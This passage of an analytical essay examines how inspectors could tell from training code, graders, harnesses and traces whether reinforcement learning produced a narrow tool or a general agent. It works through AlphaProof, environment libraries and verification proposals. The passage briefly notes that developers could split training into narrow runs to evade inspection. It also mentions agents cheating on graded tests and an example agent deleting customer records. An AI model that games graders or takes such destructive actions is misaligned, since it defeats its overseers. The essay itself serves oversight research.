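1. `intro P Q h` assumes "P and Q" and names this assumption h.
2. `constructor` splits the goal into two subgoals, Q and P.
3. `exact h.2` proves Q.
4. `exact h.1` proves P.

The proof has four tactics but a return of −3, because the last two are on separate branches and only the longest branch counts. Hubert and colleagues give a shorter proof, `intro P Q h; simp [h]`, which has a better return of −2. They chose this way of counting partly because it encourages the model to split a problem into parts of similar difficulty.

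AlphaProof's reward is a penalty for each step, with no bonus for finishing. The network still learns only from finished proofs, because the training code discards failed attempts. It learns to reproduce the tactics in each proof and to predict the return, which amounts to estimating how many steps remain. The search uses that estimate to favour short routes. With the settings in Hubert and colleagues' supplement, a position one step from the end gets a value of 1, and a position eleven steps away gets about 0.90. In effect, AlphaProof combines a pass-or-fail check on the whole episode with a bias toward shorter proofs.

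AlphaProof's network has 3 billion parameters. It first learned to predict text about code and mathematics, then imitated about 300,000 steps from human-written Lean proofs. Reinforcement learning needed far more problems than people had written in Lean, so a version of Google's Gemini model translated about a million problems into 80 million formal statements. A bad translation could still be a useful exercise, since AlphaProof could try to prove or disprove it.

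At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, AlphaProof solved three of the five non-geometry problems after people had translated them into Lean. One was the hardest problem of the contest, which only five human contestants solved. Another system, AlphaGeometry 2, solved the geometry problem. Together they scored 28 out of 42 points, one short of a gold medal, and became the first AI system to reach medal level. AlphaProof spent two to three days on each of its three problems while training further on variants of each one.

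### What the signs detect

An inspector relying on episode horizon would flag both AlphaZero and AlphaProof. AlphaProof's number of turns depends on what the inspector counts. One of Hubert and colleagues' sample proofs, for a 2020 Olympiad problem, has only two tactics, while others have more than twenty. During training, the search for a proof could run up to 16,000 simulations. By any of these counts, the model acts more than once and responds to what Lean returns.

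Credit assignment is also a sign of agent training in both systems, though a less clear one in AlphaZero. In AlphaProof, the value target changes at every step of the example proof, from −3 to −2 to −1, and tactics the search abandoned get no credit. AlphaZero's value estimate has the same target, z, for all of a player's positions in a game, so an inspector could argue that its code doesn't divide the reward. But the search gives each move its own target, which serves much the same purpose.

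Intermediate checks are a less reliable sign of agent training. AlphaZero has none, which would wrongly suggest that it is tool AI. AlphaProof receives a reward of −1 for each tactic, whether or not the tactic helps, so the reward measures length rather than progress. Yet a reward at every step, along with a program that tests every tactic, could look like strong evidence of an agent.

AlphaZero and AlphaProof were both trained as agents, so the flags on horizon and credit assignment are correct. Both systems also plan more explicitly than any of the language-model agents discussed so far, because their code searches through possible futures and compares them. But the signs don't detect how little either system can do outside its own domain. Even Cohen and colleagues' rule on planning agents needs its capability condition to distinguish a chess program from a dangerous system.

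### Where the narrowness comes from

AlphaZero's chess network has 4,672 possible outputs, one for each way a piece might move from each square. The program sets the probability of illegal moves to zero. None of the outputs sends a message or runs a command, so a fixed list like this is about the best evidence of narrowness an inspector could get.

AlphaProof has no fixed list of moves. It writes tactics as text, and Hubert and colleagues describe the space of possible tactics as open-ended. Lean rejects any text that isn't a valid step, but it is also a general programming language, so whether a tactic could do anything beyond changing a proof depends on how the developer set up the computer that runs it. The time limits and the cap on very large numbers in AlphaProof's environment are there for speed and stability. The evaluation software in NVIDIA's *Math (formal language)* runs Lean in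 a sandbox, and an inspector would need to check that sandbox's permissions, as with ReTool's Python interpreter.

The domain is easier to establish, provided the inspector looks at the trained network as well as the algorithm. Silver and colleagues used the same algorithm with nearly identical settings for all three games, but trained a separate network for each. *Learning to Play* (2026) points out that a network trained on shogi cannot play Go well. A general learning algorithm can therefore produce a very narrow system.

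When AlphaProof searches for a proof, it can save a proof state, try a tactic, and return to the saved state if the tactic doesn't help. This requires an environment that the developer can restore exactly. An agent on a live website can't undo posting a message, so training that depends on undoing actions probably takes place in a simulation. But developers can also restore copies of websites and whole computers, so the skills learned this way may still be useful elsewhere.

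### Breadth as a fourth consideration

One fix is to flag a training run only if it has both long episodes and a wide variety of tasks and actions, but measuring that variety with simple counts gives strange results.

| System | Training tasks | Kind of task | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero (chess) | One starting position | Chess | 4,672 possible moves |
| AlphaProof | About 80 million statements | Lean proofs | Tactics, written as text |
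| DeepSWE | About 4,500 problems | Software repair | Four tools, including a shell |
| Nemotron 3 Super | Tasks from 21 environments | Programming, search, mathematics, chat and others | Different in each environment |

AlphaProof has by far the most tasks in the first three rows, and AlphaZero has over a thousand times as many listed actions as DeepSWE. But one of DeepSWE's four actions is a shell, which can run almost any program on the machine. An inspector therefore has to consider what the actions can affect and treat millions of similar tasks as one kind.

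The result still depends on whether the rule requires variety in both tasks and actions or in either one. DeepSWE trained on a single kind of task, so requiring both would exempt it along with AlphaProof. Requiring either would cover DeepSWE, because its shell allows varied actions, but could still exempt AlphaProof if its sandbox were secure. DeepSeek-R1 would remain tool AI under both versions, however varied its training, because its episodes are single-turn. Breadth is useful only in combination with horizon, and it doesn't fix the case of PivotRL, where the literal horizon already gave the wrong result.

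General agents are easier to recognise by this test. *Nemotron 3 Super* describes training a model across 21 environments, partly to make it more robust across tasks. The paper on its successor, *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), describes a single reinforcement learning stage that included command-line work, office tasks, software engineering, search and mathematics. The developers also used many different harnesses so that the model wouldn't adapt too closely to one. This seems better evidence that they intended to build a general agent than any count of tasks, because developers who wanted a system for one fixed setting would have little reason to vary the harness.

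A narrow training run can also produce a broad system if the starting model is already broad. AlphaZero began with random weights, so all its abilities came from training on one game. DeepSWE began as a general chat model, and training on software repair added agent skills to its existing abilities. AlphaProof falls between the two because its earlier training was extensive but limited to code and mathematics. An inspector should therefore find out what the starting model could do and add up all the training on the same weights. Otherwise a developer could divide one broad programme into several narrow runs and pass every inspection.

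### Proof checkers and general agents

It might seem that a Lean checker at least identifies a specialised mathematics system. A grader based on Lean is, in outline:

```
def grade_proof(statement, proof):
    if has_placeholder(proof) or has_extra_axioms(proof):
        return 0
    return 1 if lean_accepts(statement, proof) else 0
```

The first condition rejects proofs that leave a gap or assume something that isn't a standard axiom. AlphaProof's proofs go through a final check like this, but the function includes nothing about how the proof was found.

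In *LEAP*, Kung, Song and colleagues (2026) gave Gemini 3.1 Pro, a general language model, the 12 problems of the 2025 Putnam competition for undergraduates. The model solved none of them when it had to write each proof in one go, even with 128 attempts per problem. Their agent harness, also called LEAP, prompts the same model to divide a theorem into smaller lemmas, uses Lean to confirm that the lemmas would be enough to prove the theorem, and stores the ones it proves for reuse. With this harness, the model solved all 12 problems without any special training in Lean. *Numina-Lean-Agent* (2026) describes a prover built on Claude Code, Anthropic's general coding agent, that also solved all 12.

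AlphaProof is an agent by its training, but a more general agent can also use it as a tool. Tsoukalas, Kovsharov and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search*, built an agent from Gemini 3.1 Pro that could call AlphaProof to fill gaps in a proof. The agent solved 9 of 353 open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, for a few hundred dollars each. On one of them, AlphaProof failed to prove a lemma, so Gemini divided it into smaller pieces, and AlphaProof proved them all.

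Tsoukalas and colleagues also tested a simpler version of the agent, with only Gemini and the Lean compiler, on the same nine problems. It solved all nine too, but cost more on the harder ones. They see a shift from specially trained provers to general models in simple loops. If that continues, Lean checkers will increasingly appear in the training of general models. NVIDIA's *Browse Environments* already lists a Lean checker in the same collection as web search and workplace tasks. An inspector who found only the checker couldn't tell whether it was used for single-answer training, for a narrow system like AlphaProof, or as one exercise among many for a general agent.

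## Environment packages: what an inspector can and cannot read in them

Developers now distribute tasks and graders in standard packages, so a Lean checker can appear alongside web-search tasks. A training program can load a package, run a model on its tasks and collect the scores, whatever the subject. An inspector can therefore expect to find the grader in a predictable place. But the grader may be only one of several interchangeable parts, and some of the others may be in a different company's code.

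### The parts and their names

A complete training set-up has six parts. For the bug in the billing library, the task data would be the bug report and the lists of tests. The starting state is a container with the unrepaired code, and the tools are a shell and a file editor. The harness runs the model in a loop, and the grader runs the held-back tests. The training settings specify the algorithm, the number of attempts per task and the maximum number of turns.

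NVIDIA's developer guide *Mastering Agentic Techniques* lists the dataset, harness, verifier and state as the parts of an environment. The training settings are usually somewhere else. Libraries divide and name the parts differently. The table compares the verifiers library, from the AI infrastructure company Prime Intellect, with OpenEnv and NVIDIA's NeMo Gym. OpenEnv's maintainers describe it in the Agentic AI Foundation's *Training agents for real-world tasks with OpenEnv* (2026).

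| Part | verifiers | NeMo Gym | OpenEnv |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting state | `setup` | `seed_session` | `reset` |
| Tools | In the task set, the harness or both | Functions in the "resources server" | Actions that `step` accepts |
| Grader | A function marked `@vf.reward` | `verify` | The reward that `step` returns |

Some of these names could mislead an inspector. NVIDIA's *NeMo Gym* uses multiple-choice questions as an introductory example, and running it starts a component called `mcqa_simple_agent`. In OpenEnv, every call to `step` returns a numeric reward, so a reward field at each turn is not evidence of intermediate checks. The same is true of AgentGym-RL's loop.

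### A data-analysis package, file by file

Harbor is a format for agent tasks that the verifiers library can load directly. Hugging Face's *Harbor Integration for Training LLMs with Environments* explains how to use the same format with TRL, Hugging Face's training library. Its example is a collection of data-analysis tasks in which the model explores files in a sandbox and writes down an answer. Each task is a folder:

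```
tasks/<task_id>/
    instruction.md
    task.toml
    environment/
    tests/
```

Suppose a task asks which region had the highest sales, and the figures are in a set of spreadsheets.

`instruction.md` contains the question. Its wording may suggest that the model will have to look something up, which hints at the horizon. An inspector who opens the assembled training dataset instead will find an empty prompt for every task, because the library adds the instruction only when an episode starts.

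`task.toml` contains settings and descriptive data, such as the task's difficulty and the correct answer, "North". It shows none of the three signs.

`environment/` contains the recipe for building the container, including any steps that put the spreadsheets in it. This is a stronger hint about the horizon because the container has information that the model needs and the prompt lacks. DeepSeek-R1's training also used sandboxes, but only to run finished programs for the grader.

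The `tests/` directory contains the grader, a script that writes the reward. Hugging Face's integration runs it once, after the episode. If the script only compares the submitted answer with "North", there are no intermediate checks.

The other two relevant files are outside the task folder, and one of them defines the harness. Hugging Face's default harness gives the model only a shell tool, and the model submits its answer by writing it to a file. A second harness adds a Python session that keeps its variables between calls, and a third has six shell tools and four tools for keeping notes. In this library, every public function in the harness class becomes a tool, so an inspector can list the model's possible actions by reading the class.

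The last file is the training script. Hugging Face's example uses GRPO with eight attempts per task and sets `max_tool_calling_iterations` to 25. The script also specifies the reward function. The default function reads the score from `tests/`, but a developer can substitute another.

| File | Episode horizon | Credit assignment | Intermediate checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| `instruction.md` | A hint | – | – |
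| `task.toml` | – | – | – |
| `environment/` | A stronger hint | – | – |
| `tests/` | – | – | What the default grader scores |
| Harness class | Whether the model can act before it answers | – | – |
| Training script | The limit on tool calls | The algorithm | Which reward function applies |

An inspector with only the task folder could not determine the horizon or the credit assignment. The inspector could determine the checks only by assuming that the developer kept the default reward.

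Some graders do refer to an agent's actions, like the one that rewarded a successful search. NVIDIA's guide suggests rewarding a coding agent 0.1 for selecting the right tool, 0.2 for a valid intermediate result, 0.3 for passing a partial test and 1 for completing the task, and deducting 1 for an unsafe action. But the guide advises developers to start with a plain 1 or 0 and add intermediate rewards only if they measure real progress, so many agent graders will contain no rewards for individual actions.

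The same guide's first exercise is the reverse case, because its grader plainly refers to a tool but the episode is a single turn, as in PivotRL. The model receives a request to create a calendar event and writes one tool call. The grader gives 0.4 for the right tool, up to 0.4 for the right details and 0.2 if the call runs safely.

### One task, different harnesses

Earlier versions of verifiers ran the loop of turns inside the environment, so a developer who had the environment also had the harness. Will Brown of Prime Intellect explained why the company changed this design in *Modern Post-Training*, a 2026 conference talk. The design worked well while developers were moving from single answers to simple tool use. But coding agents such as OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code have their own loops, and the company had to keep extending the design to support command-line agents.

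Prime Intellect's *verifiers v1*, the announcement of the new design in July 2026, divides an environment into a task set, a harness and a runtime. The runtime is the place where the harness runs, such as a container or a cloud sandbox. The announcement illustrates the division with 100 addition questions, one of which is "What is 17 + 17?" The grader is, in outline:

```
def exact_match(trace, answer):
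    return 1 if trace.last_reply == answer else 0
```

The developer can run these questions with a "null" harness, which has no tools. The model then writes one reply and the grader compares it with 34, which is single-answer verification. The developer can also run them with Kimi Code, a full coding agent. The model could then write a script, run it, read the output and only then reply. The grader and the reward would be the same. The choice is in a configuration file along these lines:

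```
[taskset]
id = "addition"

[harness]
id = "null"
```

In this design, changing the last line can change the horizon from one turn to many, so the grader file alone no longer determines the horizon. An inspector can't tell the horizon from the grader's input either, because the function receives the trace, a record of the whole episode, whether there is one turn or many, although it reads only the last reply.

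Not every task set works with every harness, and Brown describes basic checks that compare what a task set requires with what a harness supports. The spreadsheet question would be hopeless with the null harness, because the model could not open the files. An inspector can therefore learn something from a task's requirements, but not always much, because some tasks can be attempted with or without tools. SWE-RL turned software repair into a single-answer task by putting the files in the prompt, and a model can attempt a factual question from memory or with a search engine.

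#### Training inside a finished product

A coding agent's harness normally sends each request to a model over the network. Prime Intellect's software puts a server between the two that forwards each request to the model in training, records the exact tokens and their probabilities, and returns the reply. The harness runs as it would for an ordinary customer, so its code can be identical in training and in use and need not contain anything about rewards.

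Hugging Face's Harbor integration doesn't support agents installed inside the container. The training library must run the agent loop itself, because an installed agent would use its own model and leave only a log, without the token probabilities that training needs.

Several other projects connect existing harnesses to training. Microsoft Research's *Agent Lightning v1.0* (2026) presents a framework of about 3,500 lines for connecting existing agents to reinforcement learning without rebuilding them. *Train the agent where it actually runs* describes a system called Polar. Its developers used GRPO to train a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model on one collection of repair tasks in four coding harnesses, including Codex and Claude Code. FineEnvs' *The ultimate guide to multi-harness RL*, hosted on Hugging Face, covers this kind of training.

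A product name such as Codex in the harness field of a training configuration is strong evidence of agent training, probably stronger than anything in the grader. An inspector can easily overlook the field because it contains only a name and the code it refers to may belong to another company.

#### Traces and training settings

The trace can resolve much of this uncertainty. According to Prime Intellect's *Environment Hub*, the library's documentation, a trace holds a run's messages, rewards and errors, along with a separate record of each model call, including its timing. An inspector could use a set of traces to count the turns that brought new information and add up the time they took, neither of which any grader records.

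Training samples are a poor substitute for traces because both the verifiers library and Qwen-CUA's developers can divide one long episode into several samples. The library does this when the model summarises a long history and continues from the summary, or delegates work to subagents.

Credit assignment is handled in a separate library. Prime Intellect's training software, PrimeRL, has an "algorithm" component that scores groups of attempts and assigns advantages. The configuration can select a different algorithm for each environment, so the sign might vary within a single run. Some of these algorithms also make the grader less important. In on-policy distillation, the model makes its own attempts and a teacher model supplies the probability of each token, so the learning signal need not include the task's reward. Another method, ECHO, trains the model to predict the tool output as well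 as its own actions, so the loss mask that distinguished Search-R1 would look different.

### Hundreds of thousands of tasks

In July 2026, Prime Intellect's *Scaling Agentic RL* announced a release of about 365,000 tasks in 23 task sets that all use the verifiers interface.

| Domain | Task sets | Tasks | Usual grader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software engineering | 11 | About 198,000 | Repository tests |
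| Command line | 4 | About 28,600 | Tests of the finished work |
| Web and document search | 8 | About 137,600 | Mostly a judge model that checks the answer |

There are far fewer graders than tasks because most task sets score all their tasks the same way. This makes reading the graders more practical than the number of tasks suggests. OpenSWE is an exception, with a separate evaluation script for each of its 36,884 released tasks. Another set needs about 3,600 lines of code just to interpret test results from different programming languages.

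Seven of the eight search sets contain only questions and scoring, so the harness has to supply the search tool. These seven account for more than a third of all the tasks. Prime Intellect released them expressly for training agents, but an inspector would find in them only questions, reference answers and a judge, which could equally be material for a question-answering system. The eighth, BrowseComp-Plus, includes a search tool so that different models search the same documents in the same way.

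The software tasks are easier to recognise, but the timing of an inspection matters. Like ROME's developers, Prime Intellect keeps the tests out of the container until scoring, so an inspector who examined it halfway through an episode would find the repository but no grader. The company considers this only a partial defence against cheating, because the tests still run in the container where the agent worked. It plans to move grading to a separate sandbox.

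A published task set may also differ from the version a developer trains on. Prime Intellect tested many of the software tasks by checking that the known repair passed and that an unrepaired repository failed. R2E-Gym lost 56 of its 4,578 tasks, while ByteDance's Multi-SWE lost 2,471 of its 4,703. To identify which tasks a model trained on, an inspector needs the exact version and any filters as well as the collection's name.

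NVIDIA trained Nemotron 3 Super with 21 verifiers and 37 datasets, which produced about 1.2 million episodes. That averages about 57,000 episodes per verifier, though there is no reason to think NVIDIA divided them evenly. A list of the verifiers would show what kinds of work the model was trained on, but not how much of each.

### Judge models as graders

Developers can use a judge model where a fixed rule would be too rigid, as WebArena does for some replies. The grading code may then be a single call to the judge, with the grading standard in a prompt or a list of criteria. An inspector would need that text, the name of the judge model and a record of what the judge receives.

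The last of these matters most. Suppose two agents submit the same correct patch for `split_bill`, but one ran the existing tests first and the other deleted a folder of customer records. A judge that receives only the patch has to score them equally, while one that receives the whole episode can penalise the second agent for the deletion and may well be instructed to.

A judge that receives only the result is little more than a flexible answer check. Most of Prime Intellect's search sets use judges this way, to compare the final answer with an accepted one. Criteria about how the agent acted are better evidence of agent training. If the judge has to check whether the agent ran the tests before submitting, the developer must expect the system to run tests. Such a criterion also checks an intermediate step, even if the judge reads everything at the end.

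A judge with access to the whole episode may not use it, just as the addition grader doesn't use most of its trace. A judge may also contribute little to training. The OpenEnv maintainers describe an exercise where a model had to draw a pelican on a bicycle. Simple checks rewarded bicycle-like shapes even though the model hadn't learned to draw the bird. Adding a visual judge didn't help because its feedback gave that model too little to learn from.

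#### Feedback that is not part of the reward

Judges can also teach a model in ways that the reward doesn't record. Frans, Rush and colleagues (2026), in *Stabilizing On-Policy Targeted Guidance in Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, trained a coding agent at Cursor, which makes a code editor with built-in AI. The reward comes only at the end of an episode τ and is a weighted sum of criteria:

R(τ) = Σᵢ λᵢRᵢ(τ)

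The most important criterion is whether the code passes hidden tests. Other criteria include writing style and correct tool use, and judge models score many of them.

A model cannot learn some criteria from this reward because it never satisfies them by chance. In one experiment, the developers changed a search tool's format so that each call had to include the number of lines to return. The model never used the new format, even with an example in the prompt, so no attempt earned the reward for it.

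Frans and colleagues added a second signal, which works as follows.

1. The agent completes an episode, and a check finds a turn that breaks a criterion, such as a search in the old format.
2. The training program inserts a hint just before that turn, for example a reminder of the new format.
3. The program calculates how probable each token would be if the same model had read the hint.
4. The update moves the model, without the hint, towards those probabilities for that turn only.

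The full training loss is

L = L_GRPO + λ Σₜ KL(π(· | sₜ) ‖ π(· | sₜ, fₜ))

where the sum covers the turns that failed a criterion, sₜ is the history before turn t, fₜ is the hint, π gives the model's probabilities and λ sets the weight of the second signal. KL is a standard measure of the difference between two sets of probabilities.

One of several style criteria in a test was to include a table in the final message. The agent met it 0% of the time after training with GRPO alone and 85% of the time with the hints. It passed the coding tests 33% of the time in both cases. Cursor used a version of the method for its Composer 2.5 model.

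The training identifies individual turns that went wrong and corrects them separately, which is close to what the signs for intermediate checks and credit assignment are meant to detect. The evidence is in the list of hints and the additional term in the loss. An inspector who read only the reward function would find a single score at the end, which GRPO would divide equally among the turns, and both facts would wrongly suggest tool AI.

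### Why the disclosure has to be complete

One package can be enough to prove agent training if it comes with the harness and logs that show the developer used it. To rule out agent training, an inspector needs an account of everything that changed the model's weights, because a developer with an honest, working mathematics grader may also have used another grader for software repair. Large developers routinely use many graders at once.

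A rough comparison suggests that an inspector who had seen 90% of a developer's episodes could still have missed enough training to produce a coding agent. DeepSWE was trained for 200 steps, with eight attempts at each of 64 tasks in each step, for a total of 102,400 episodes. That is less than a tenth of the number NVIDIA generated for Nemotron 3 Super, although the models and tasks differ.

A list of every reward function would also be incomplete, because developers use the same packages for supervised training. Brown recommends treating a teacher model as one more source of episodes. Polar's developers had a 122-billion-parameter model work through repair tasks and kept the episodes whose final patch passed. They used the grader to select examples to imitate, not to supply a reward. The conversion of Kimi-Dev showed that a few thousand such examples can turn a suitable model into a working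 agent.

A useful disclosure would therefore work backwards from the released model through each stage of training. For each stage, it would give the data, the harness, the learning signal and the number of episodes, with enough traces to check those claims. Some of the records may belong to another company, as with PivotRL's expert model.

### What verification proposals offer

Proposals for international agreements have considered how to check such claims, though mainly to limit the scale of training. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is a proposal from researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that wants a halt to the development of superintelligence. It would prohibit training runs above about 10^24 operations and require approval and monitoring for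 runs between 10^22 and 10^24. Inspectors would verify that these medium-sized runs use only approved methods, for example from a whitelist, and no new algorithms.

Inspectors would presumably have to examine how a training run works as well as how large it is. The purpose of a whitelist of algorithms is to detect forbidden research, since a new algorithm would be a sign that someone had carried it out. The whitelist would not distinguish tool AI from agents, because GRPO was used to train both DeepSeek-R1 and AgentGym-RL's web agent. To distinguish them, it would also have to specify permitted harnesses and turn limits.

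Scher and colleagues propose prohibiting concentrations of more than about 16 Nvidia H100 chips, or their equivalent, outside monitored facilities. DeepSWE's final run used 64, so the proposal would at least bring inspectors to the buildings where runs of that size take place.

MIRI's *Summary* of an earlier report on verification, published in March 2026, suggests that data centres log their chips' activity for later audit and that inspectors re-run a fraction of the work on hardware both sides trust. The logs could help an inspector check whether a developer has disclosed all its runs. If the disclosed runs accounted for only 70% of the logged activity, the inspector would know to ask about the rest. Re-running an agent's episodes exactly would be difficult, because the model picks its tokens at random and websites or test timings can vary. But with the saved weights, an inspector could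 recalculate the probabilities of the tokens in a trace and compare them with the recorded probabilities. This should show whether that model plausibly wrote the text.

MIRI also notes that inspection can conflict with commercial and national secrecy. Training runs may be sensitive, so methods that do not expose the code, weights or training data would help. Power consumption and network traffic can help distinguish large-scale training from ordinary use, but they seem unlikely to show whether a grader scored one reply or the end of a forty-turn episode. An inspector would need the records that developers most want to protect to determine this. For model evaluations, MIRI suggests running only mutually approved code inside secure hardware. A similar arrangement might let a program count turns in the traces and report the totals without revealing what the traces contain.

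Nobody appears to have published a test of how well people can tell from a training run's code whether it produced an agent, so human inspectors' rates of false alarms and misses are unknown. A test could give reviewers the code from a range of training runs, without the accompanying papers, and ask which runs produced agents. Comparing reviewers who had only the graders with others who also had the harness, the configuration and some traces would measure how much each part adds.
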